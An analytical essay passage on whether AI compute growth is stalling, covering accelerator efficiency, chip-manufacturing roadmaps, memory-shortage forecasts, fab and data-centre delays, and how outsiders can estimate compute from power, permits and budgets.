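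Work per watt at 16 bits rose about 1.8-fold from the A100 to the H100 and 1.6-fold from the H100 to the B200. Nvidia's specification page doesn't list Rubin's power, but trade-press reports have put its maximum at 1,800 W or more. Rubin would have to use less than about 1,780 W to improve on the B200, so if the reports are right, work per watt at 16 bits has stopped improving. At 8 bits it would still have more than doubled, because Nvidia gave Rubin far more capacity for low-precision arithmetic.

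That choice hurt some users. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and the B200's rate for these is 45% below the H100's. Blackwell Ultra cut the rate much further, to 10 teraFLOPS for eight chips together, against 296 for eight B200s. Rubin's own circuits reach about half the H100's rate, though Nvidia says software that builds 64-bit results out of lower-precision operations can raise it to 200 teraFLOPS. Observer reports that in November 2026 the company introduced a separate Rubin chip for simulation, due in 2028. For the minority of customers, such as some climate modellers, who need 64-bit numbers and cannot use the emulation, speed per chip stopped rising with the H100, and the growing petaFLOPS figures in Nvidia's announcements masked that stall.

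### The case for the headline

Most buyers care about a model's answers, speed and price, not how many bits each multiplication uses. Tirumala and Wong report that Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model scored 81.1 on a standard test of knowledge both at 16 bits and after conversion to 4. A smaller version scored slightly higher at 4 bits. If accuracy holds, the 4.5-fold gain is real for the customer. The evidence is thin because it comes from the vendor and from one multiple-choice test, but developers have since widely adopted low-precision formats for running models.

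The second die is also a real gain, because a link carrying 10 terabytes a second joins the two dies and lets software treat them as one chip. Developers who split a model across separate chips lose time moving data between them.

Linking all the chips in a rack can add more than improvements to the chip itself. NVIDIA claims that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips runs a large language model 30 times as fast as the same number of H100s and is 25 times as energy-efficient, but trains models only four times as fast. The chip's gain per watt is 1.6 when both chips use the same number format, and a smaller format doubles it to 3.2. The test conditions explain much of the remaining factor of about eight in energy efficiency. The test uses a 1.8-trillion-parameter model that must produce each token (a piece of a word) within 50 milliseconds. A model that size has to be spread over many chips, and the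 H100's fastest links join only eight. On the older GPT-3, which has a tenth as many parameters, the slides by Tirumala and Wong show a speed gain of 6 instead of 30. All these figures were projections.

Some of these gains could stall because they can be repeated only a few more times. Designers can halve a 4-bit format at most twice before reaching a single bit, and models may not tolerate such low precision. Die area also has little room left to grow. Nvidia's largest dies measured 815 mm² with Volta in 2017, 826 mm² with the A100 and 814 mm² with the H100, while the most a lithography tool can print in one exposure is 858 mm². Adding dies to a package has no such hard limit, but each one needs more silicon, memory and power, so it raises the package's speed much more than the work done per dollar or per watt.

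### Processes and lithography

AI accelerators have tended to adopt a manufacturing process two to four years after the first products made with it. TSMC started volume production at 3 nm in December 2022, and Rubin, which uses a 3 nm process, shipped in August 2026. The gains that accelerators can expect from new transistors are therefore mostly published before the chips ship.

TSMC's roadmap has density continuing to grow slowly after the small gain of its 2 nm process. In April 2024 the company announced A16, with production planned for the second half of 2026. A16 brings power in from the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires at the front and suits large, hot processors, but TSMC advertised only 7–10% more density than the improved 2 nm version. Products usually follow the start of production by some months, so buyers had no reason to expect A16 chips before 2027.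 TSMC scheduled the next full generation, A14, for 2028, with about 20% more density than 2 nm. That is around 6% a year, slightly less than the 7–8% of the two previous steps. The headline numbers for accelerators will therefore have to come from something other than density.

Intel's 18A process reached customers in January 2026. In October 2025 the company's finance chief had said that yields were good enough to supply the first product but not yet good enough for normal profit margins. Intel gave a more important warning in its July 2025 quarterly filing, which said that it might pause or abandon the next process, 14A, and its successors without a significant outside customer. No Intel roadmap slide had ever made a process conditional like this. Securities law gives companies a reason to put such conditions in writing, so outsiders should read the risk section of a filing alongside the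 slides.

High-numerical-aperture (high-NA) EUV is the next lithography tool. It raises *NA* from 0.33 to 0.55, which reduces the calculated half-pitch from 16 nm to 9.8 nm at a *k*₁ of 0.4. In 2021 and 2022, Intel and ASML expected it to be in production from 2025. Intel then brought out its 18A process with the older tools and moved high-NA EUV to 14A, with early production planned for 2027. The expected date thus slipped by at least two years over about four years. TSMC said in 2025 that its A14 process would not need high-NA EUV.

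As with the first EUV tools, the wait depends on whether multiple patterning becomes too expensive. AI chips, the industry's fastest-growing product, are not an easy first use for the new tool because it prints a field only half as large, 429 mm². Dies like the H100's would not fit, so designers would have to use smaller dies or stitch two exposures together.

Packaging has become the main way around the limit on die size. TSMC's CoWoS method places several dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin base that wires them together. In 2024 the company planned a base with eight times the area of the largest single die for 2027, and a year later it raised this to 9.5 times without changing the date. Capacity was harder to forecast. In July 2023 TSMC expected the CoWoS shortage to ease towards the end of 2024, but in July 2024 it hoped it would ease in 2025 or 2026.

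The shortage can also move to another part of the package. In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the boards on which finished packages sit. The agreements fund extra capacity at existing factories, and that capacity can come into use much sooner than a new plant.

### A shortage until 2030

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside the processor to feed it data. Each Rubin chip needs eight stacks, so Nvidia would use 576,000 stacks to build 1,000 racks a month. SK Hynix had 58% of the market by revenue in early 2026, so its forecasts serve as an informal roadmap for memory supply.

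| 2026 | Forecast end of the shortage | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| March | 2030 | company considering a share listing in the United States |
| June | 2030 | plan to double wafer capacity in five years; listing filed |
| 10 July | beyond 2030 | first day of trading on Nasdaq |
| 27 August | end of 2030 | press conference for a subsidised plant in Indiana |

Chey Tae-won, chairman of the parent group, made the first two forecasts (Reuters, *SK Group chairman says wafer shortage to last until 2030*, 2026; Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity over five years*, 2026). Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, made the other two. In July he also told Yang and Li that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history (*SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*, 2026). The company's shares were up 13% that afternoon.

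Suppliers gain much from forecasting scarcity. Customers who expect to run short sign longer contracts, accept higher prices and order early, and some order more than they need, which makes the shortage look worse. Investors have less reason to fear that new factories will stand idle, a worry Yang and Li raise about South Korea's plan to double its memory capacity within five years. Governments are also more willing to provide funding. The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026) lists $458 million in US grants and up to $500 million in loans for the company's Indiana project.

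The supplier also controls part of the outcome. A doubling in five years is growth of about 15% a year. In August 2025, SK Hynix had forecast that the HBM market would grow by 30% a year to 2030, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix expects AI memory market to grow 30% a year* (2025). The first figure is for wafers and the second is for money, and each wafer will hold more bits in 2030, so the gap between them does not measure the shortage. But if a company plans to expand more slowly than it expects its market to grow, its forecast of tight supply partly reflects its own plans.

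There are still reasons to take the forecast seriously. Chey said building a factory on a new site takes more than five years, so little of the capacity announced in 2026 can arrive before 2030. In August the board approved about $38 billion of investment through 2031, which suggests that it believes the forecast. A supplier also has a reason not to exaggerate a shortage, because forecasting a long one encourages competitors to build. Micron had raised its American investment plan from $200 billion to more than $250 billion the day before the July interview. TSMC's record with CoWoS also suggests that suppliers can underestimate how long a shortage will last.

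UBS, a bank rather than a memory maker, expected DRAM to stay short until at least the second quarter of 2028. The two forecasts agree for about a year and a half from December 2026, and an outsider should not rely on them much beyond that. Memory makers have been badly wrong about demand before, and SK Hynix made an operating loss as recently as 2023. Money Today's *Memory shortage until the end of 2030* (2026) reports Kwak's view that the next downturn will differ from past ones, with demand slowing rather than collapsing. Contract prices would be a better guide than his prediction, because they would start to fall before a glut became obvious.

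A memory shortage also differs from a stall in memory technology. A shortage limits how many accelerators Nvidia can ship and affects what they cost, but each new chip can still be faster than the last.

### Announced fabs

The table compares the production date that companies first gave for new fabs (chip factories) in the United States, Europe and Japan with a later one. A year in brackets shows when the company gave the later date.

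| Plant | Announced | First date | Later date or outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2020 | 2024 | producing since late 2024 | none |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 (2026) | 1 year |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | 2021 | late 2024 | 2026 (2024) | about 2 years |
| Intel Ohio | 2022 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 (2025) | 5–6 years |
| SK Hynix Indiana (packaging) | 2024 | late 2028 | third quarter of 2029 (2026) | up to 1 year |
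| Intel Magdeburg, Germany | 2022 | 2027 | cancelled in 2025 | – |
| TSMC Dresden, Germany | 2023 | late 2027 | late 2027 (2025) | none so far |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | 2021 | late 2024 | producing since December 2024 | none |
| Rapidus Hokkaido, Japan | 2022 | 2027 | 2027 (2025) | none so far |

Delays have varied more by company than by region. TSMC's longest delay is a year. Intel delayed one plant by at least five years and cancelled another, along with an assembly plant in Poland. Dresden and Rapidus have not yet reached their target dates, so their lack of delays is weak evidence, and Rapidus has never manufactured chips in volume.

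Labour and construction problems caused some of the setbacks, but a lack of customers did more damage. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, though production then began in late 2024. Samsung slowed work on its Texas plant while it had too few orders, and its position improved when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025. Intel said it was matching its spending in Ohio to demand. Its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, cancelled the Magdeburg plant in July 2025, saying the company had invested too much, too soon, without adequate demand.

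Demand for AI chips had the opposite effect at TSMC, which had postponed its second Arizona fab to 2028 but moved the date up to 2027 as customers asked for more capacity. In each of these cases, the plant's schedule changed with orders. None of the companies blamed an unworkable process, so a late fab is poor evidence that a technology is reaching its limit, though it does restrict how many chips a country can produce.

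In April 2024 SK Hynix promised mass production at its Indiana plant in the second half of 2028. Under the August 2026 schedule, cleanroom operations start in the second half of 2028 and volume production follows in the third quarter of 2029. The delay is easy to miss because both schedules have a milestone in the second half of 2028.

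## 2025–2026: announced data centres, power and compute spending

AI accelerators need buildings, cooling and electricity, and AI firms have announced schedules for those as well. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. A month later Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, began building the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which builds for Anthropic, have each announced sites of about a gigawatt (GW, 1,000 megawatts) or more.

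The announcements mix two measures of power capacity. IT power covers only the computers, while facility power includes cooling and other equipment and is usually 20–50% higher. The eight buildings at the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, can therefore be listed at about 824 MW of IT power or 1.2 GW of facility power. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks 99 such sites, estimates their average consumption at 60–80% of capacity.

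### Measuring a data centre from outside

Companies rarely publish meter readings, so outsiders start with satellite images. These show cleared land, then roofs, then substations, backup generators and rows of cooling units. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which makes cooling a good guide to power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that converts the number and size of the fans on a unit into the heat it can remove. Then

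IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the model gave seven cooling towers a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out at about 212 MW.

If the number of chips is known, a second formula is more reliable:

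IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

SpaceX's share prospectus put the power for the servers housing Colossus 2's first 110,000 processors at about 210 MW, which gives 239 MW of IT power. This method's weakness is that the chip count usually comes from the company. Building and air-quality permits help check both results because they list generators, turbines and planned completion dates, but these plans can change.

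Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. From June to early November 2026 it estimated Colossus 2 at 946 MW, so the true figure was probably between about 680 and 1,320 MW. In November, Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2 second, behind Amazon's 1,037 MW site at New Carlisle, Indiana. The gap between the two estimates is far too small to show which site was larger. By the end of the month Epoch had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and ranked it first.

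In one larger error, Epoch's analysts first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, about four times their later figure for the building now running there. New Carlisle has no outside cooling equipment to count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch's published method lacks detail on how to analyse the images, which makes its results harder to reproduce.

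It is harder to tell whether a building is running than how big it is. In mid-April 2026 Epoch AI reported that four buildings at Abilene were operating, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Days later Oracle, which owns the chips, wrote that 200 MW was operational, and Epoch halved its figure, as its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) explains. In the autumn Epoch's count was too low. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings, but Epoch's database listed four until 28 October, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

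### What the companies promised and what was running

The table compares company statements with facility power on the date given. Except for Abilene, the ranges come from multiplying Epoch's IT power figures by 1.2 and 1.4, the ratios Epoch normally uses. The New Carlisle figure for October 2025 is interpolated between two dates.

| Site | Company statement | Running at that date | Running in November 2026 |
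|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 1.2 GW by mid-2026 | 0.6 GW | about 1.2 GW |
| Colossus 2 | 1 GW in January 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.5–1.7 GW |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 GW in April 2026 | 0.6–0.7 GW | 1.5–1.7 GW |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | over 1 GW in 2026 | – | 0.8–0.9 GW |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | first building by early 2026 | opened on 16 April | 0.4–0.5 GW |
| New Carlisle, for Anthropic | "fully operational" in October 2025 | 0.5–1 GW of a planned 2.2 GW | 1.2–1.5 GW |
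| Stargate Lordstown, Ohio | operational in 2026 | – | no sign of large-scale construction in April |

Crusoe, the builder at Abilene, said in March 2025 that all eight buildings would have power by mid-2026. The first two were running within about a year of the start of vertical construction, faster than any others the research firm Cleanview has recorded. The next two missed the March 2026 date in their building permits. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found them still offline in June, although Epoch dates their opening to 23 May.

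The November figure for Abilene, the full 1.2 GW, is also less certain than it looks because it is an inference. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, and the latest satellite image in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates from July. Epoch reasoned that building 8 looked in March as building 3 had looked the previous September, and that building 3 had needed seven more months. Epoch's timeline now gives building 3 eight months, which would move the opening of building 8 from early to late November, though this difference matters little here.

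On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk called xAI's Colossus 2 the first gigawatt training cluster in the world and promised 1.5 GW for April. But 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had 239 MW of IT power that month, 490 MW in April and 946 MW by mid-June.

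Part of the gap may come from counting chips that are installed but have no power. SpaceX reports "nameplate compute draw", the number of installed processors multiplied by the power each can use. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, says it is unclear how much of the company's Memphis capacity is operational. The site joined the public grid only around the end of November 2026, after running on gas turbines and batteries. Musk said the connection would supply almost another gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm this figure.

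Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a partly independent check on Epoch's estimate, counts about 1,300 MW of generating capacity at Colossus 2 in May 2026. This agrees well with the facility power of 1,140 to 1,320 MW implied by Epoch's June estimate, although generating capacity includes spare machines and is therefore an upper limit on facility power.

Meta's Prometheus seems not to have reached a gigawatt by the end of November. Its power is hard to compare over time because Epoch changed its measure. Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* reported about 691 MW from Epoch's first map in late 2025, when Epoch was publishing facility power. A year later, Epoch's figure was 676 MW of IT power. The site had grown, although the two figures make it look slightly smaller. Epoch had also stopped counting six of the site's buildings in April 2026, after an industry expert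 told its staff that the buildings held no AI chips (Epoch AI's *Changelog*).

The other six Stargate sites had no operating capacity in April 2026, though more than 8 GW was planned for them. Builders were roofing the first building in Shackelford County, Texas, framing one in Milam County, Texas, and laying foundations in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. OpenAI had announced in September 2025 that Milam County and Lordstown together "can scale to 1.5 gigawatts over the next 18 months", or by March 2027. Epoch doesn't expect Milam County to be complete until late 2028 and gives no date for Lordstown, where it found cleared land in April.

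### Late by months

Epoch AI's forecasts provide a fairer test than the companies' slogans because they all use the same measure. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) listed when five sites would probably reach 1 GW of facility power.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026, according to Cleanview |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | by mid-June 2026 |
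| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | March 2026, "borderline" | 0.8–0.9 GW since June 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | not by the end of November |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | about November 2026 |

The three sites that reached a gigawatt took between 1.5 and 2.3 times as long as Epoch had expected in November 2025. Abilene, for example, was forecast to take eight months and took twelve. But none of the three dates moved back a month for every month that passed, as EUV's sometimes did. The Atlanta site may never reach a gigawatt with Microsoft as its only user. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, the site's four buildings are finished, and it is unclear who will use two more being built on the campus.

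Some builders say they finished early. W.Media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reports that Microsoft said in June that Fairwater in Wisconsin was "fully operational". It started on 16 April, roughly on time for the early 2026 target in Construction Digital's *Microsoft’s AI Megasite*. Microsoft's statement covered only the first phase. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the finished building at 369 MW of IT power, 16% of the 2,263 MW it projects for the whole campus.

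Between November 2025 and July 2026, Epoch's expected completion date for the rest of that campus slipped by eight months, from September 2027 to May 2028. Microsoft had meanwhile replaced its design for the later phase with a nine-building one, and graders were already preparing the ground. The projected power also fell, though by less than the raw figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) gave 3.3 GW, apparently of facility power, and the new projection is 2.7–3.2 GW on the same measure.

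New Carlisle is the best evidence that a large site can grow quickly. Amazon began construction in September 2024, and DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reports that seven of 30 planned buildings were running within seven months. Cleanview attributes New Carlisle's lead over Stargate's Abilene site partly to grid power, since Stargate's builders had to design and run their own gas plants. They had chosen on-site gas because utilities were too slow. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection had grown from two years to as many as seven.

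Data centres add capacity one building at a time, so a single site is a poor indicator of a stall. Capacity at Abilene stayed at 206 MW from late December 2025 to late May 2026, then quadrupled in less than six months if Epoch's last estimate is right.

### Why announcements add up to more than anyone will build

Large electricity users waiting for a connection in Texas had requested about 474 GW by August 2026, according to KUT News. That is more than five times the state's peak demand in August 2023 and 23 times the combined facility power of all 99 sites in Epoch's database.

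A developer can ask several utilities for the same gigawatt and build with whichever answers first. If it applies in three places, each with an option for a second phase of equal size, a one-gigawatt plan adds six gigawatts to the queue. Applying costs little compared with building, since a 2025 Texas law set a minimum study fee of $100,000 for large users, while Epoch estimates that a gigawatt of facility power costs about $30 billion. The same law requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, so legislators evidently thought duplication was common.

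Records of grid-connection queues go back further for power plants than for data centres. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only 14% of the generating capacity for which developers requested connection to American grids between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023. At that rate, 66 GW of the 474 GW would come into operation.

For data centres, Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) follows more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 MW. Its analysts expect developers to build half of them and half of those to reach their planned power, and conclude that 25% of the total will come into use. This is probably too low on its own assumptions, because it gives no credit to sites that fall short. If those reached half their planned power, the share would be

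0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375

assuming that large and small projects fare equally well. At 25% to 37.5%, the Texas queue would yield roughly 120 to 180 GW.

Even the lowest of these results, 66 GW, is hard to believe for the next few years. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center* values the construction under way in Texas in August 2026 at $89.5 billion. Epoch puts the cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $12 billion without computers and $38 billion with them. The $89.5 billion would therefore pay for about 3 GW of facility power if it includes computers and about 10 GW if it doesn't, or 1–2% of the queue. Past completion rates are too high to apply to this queue because they come from shorter ones. If speculative requests cause most of the queue's growth, the share that succeeds must fall.

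Adding up contracts leads to a similar error, because the chip supplier, builder, cloud company and power supplier for one gigawatt of computing may each announce it. In September and October 2025 OpenAI announced arrangements for 10 GW of systems with Nvidia, 6 GW with AMD and 10 GW with Broadcom, while its Stargate partners were announcing buildings. The chips would go into buildings like those, so adding the gigawatts announced for chips to those announced for buildings could count the same capacity twice.

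The contracts can also be conditional. Nvidia's arrangement began as a letter of intent, with money to follow as each gigawatt was deployed. *SpaceX*, an investment commentary by Heffernan, describes a lease under which Google rents about 110,000 processors from SpaceX for $920 million a month until June 2029. The payments total almost $29.5 billion, but after an initial period either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is then about $2.8 billion.

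A cancelled plan does not always mean lost supply. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW, but TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reported in March 2026 that the companies had dropped the plan. Microsoft then took over an adjacent 900 MW site. Adding both plans together would count much of the same power twice, and it would be wrong to treat the cancellation as a sign of falling demand.

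Permits are firmer than announcements, but developers still get them well before a site has power. In November 2026 Texas allowed 2,582 MW of gas engines at the Shackelford County site, up from 709 MW in an earlier permit. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* counts about 26 GW of such permits for data centres across the state. That total is much more plausible than 474 GW, though some developers rushed to get approval before the inauguration of a new governor who had promised a pause.

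### How much compute a budget buys

OpenAI's projected spending on compute through 2030 rose from about $600 billion to $750 billion and then to $856 billion, a total increase of 43%, according to DIGITIMES in July 2026 and CNA in September. The $600 billion figure was already something of a retreat, since CNBC had reported in February that OpenAI gave it to investors months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of $1.4 trillion in commitments over a longer period.

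A budget is a quantity multiplied by a price. If spending rises by 40% and the price of a unit of compute rises by 25%, the quantity grows by only 12%:

1.40 / 1.25 = 1.12

A 40% increase in spending buys 87% more compute if the price per unit falls by 25%, but hardly any more if the price rises by nearly 40%. An announcement of 40% more spending is therefore equally consistent with a near-stall and a near-doubling. The price could move either way, because memory is scarce and chip makers are introducing faster products every year.

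Epoch's cost estimates cannot show whether the cost per gigawatt rose or fell, because they multiply IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt regardless of the hardware or when the site opened. Abilene's estimated cost of $31.2 billion, for example, is 824 MW at that rate. Epoch justifies the fixed rate by saying that chip prices per watt have stayed nearly flat. That may have been true, but the estimates would not show a sudden rise in memory prices. The roadmap had the same weakness because it assumed that transistor cost would fall 29% a year.

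The cost per gigawatt has hardly changed since November 2025, although the figure has fallen 14%, from $44 billion to $38 billion. The older figure was per gigawatt of server power, while the newer one is per gigawatt of IT power, which is 1.14 times as large. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

Company budgets have so far shown no sign of a stall in spending. BloombergNEF says analysts sharply raised their forecasts for the 14 largest public data-centre companies between August 2025 and February 2026. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon would spend $220 billion in 2026, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Anyone who had discounted these budgets as heavily as the grid requests in the Texas queue deserve would have been badly wrong. A company that reports its capital spending every quarter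 has to explain a shortfall, but anyone can abandon a grid request without explanation.

But high spending is not evidence that compute is growing at its old rate. To establish that, an outsider would need data on chip deliveries by type, or on the IT power of finished sites and the chips inside them. Epoch collects both, but its database covered only about 45% of the world's AI compute in November 2026 (range 30% to 78%). The figure was 26% in March, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis. The database total can therefore rise quickly just because researchers find more sites.

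### Would a stall in training compute show?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI published this figure for GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld it for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Most leading American developers have since withheld theirs too, so outsiders now estimate it from the chips used, the training time and hints about the model's size.

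Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, even though OpenAI's investment in computing was rising steeply. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found better returns in the later stages of training, where a model learns to reason, and could apply those stages to a smaller base model sooner than to a huge one. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again. One smaller model does not amount to a stall, but an outsider could not have learned from site plans or budgets that training compute had fallen.

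Training competes with other uses for the same chips, so a company's total compute doesn't determine the size of its largest training run. If a company triples its compute while the share it spends on that run falls from 30% to 10%, the run stays the same size. The rest may go to experiments, smaller models or answering customers' questions, which all look the same in satellite images. Owners also rent out their sites. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as SpaceX's own AI division.

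A site does set a ceiling. At full build-out Abilene can perform about 2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. A run that used the whole site for 100 days at 35% efficiency would come to

2 × 10²¹ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.35 ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ operations

or about 300 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI could hold its training runs at a hundredth of this ceiling for years and the buildings would look no different. The ceiling is informative only if it stops rising, because then training runs must eventually stop growing as well, unless developers use several sites together or train for longer.

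The announced plans suggest that growth in the largest site's computing capacity may slow. By Epoch AI's count, that capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In late November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the trend held, the largest site in May 2028 would have the equivalent of about 8.3 million. The Wisconsin campus, which has the largest planned capacity in Epoch's ranking by power, should have 4.5 million by then. Growth from Colossus 2's capacity to that level implies a doubling time of about 11 months.

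This slowdown may only reflect how Epoch compiles its list, which includes a planned site only once construction has started. Colossus 2 went from cleared land to more than a gigawatt in less than 16 months, so construction may not yet have started on the site that will be largest in May 2028. The ITRS tables had the opposite bias, because the committee filled in distant years by extending the trend. A list of construction sites will always include fewer sites for later years, and a forecaster who ignores this will see a stall about two years away in every edition.

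Construction images are more useful for shorter-range forecasts. Epoch found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt after construction began, so if builders stopped breaking ground, outsiders could see this roughly a year before capacity stopped growing. That is useful notice for a trend with a seven-month doubling time. The method requires watching most of the large sites at once. It would show a halt caused by a shortage of money, power or permission to build, but not a developer's decision to stop enlarging its training runs.
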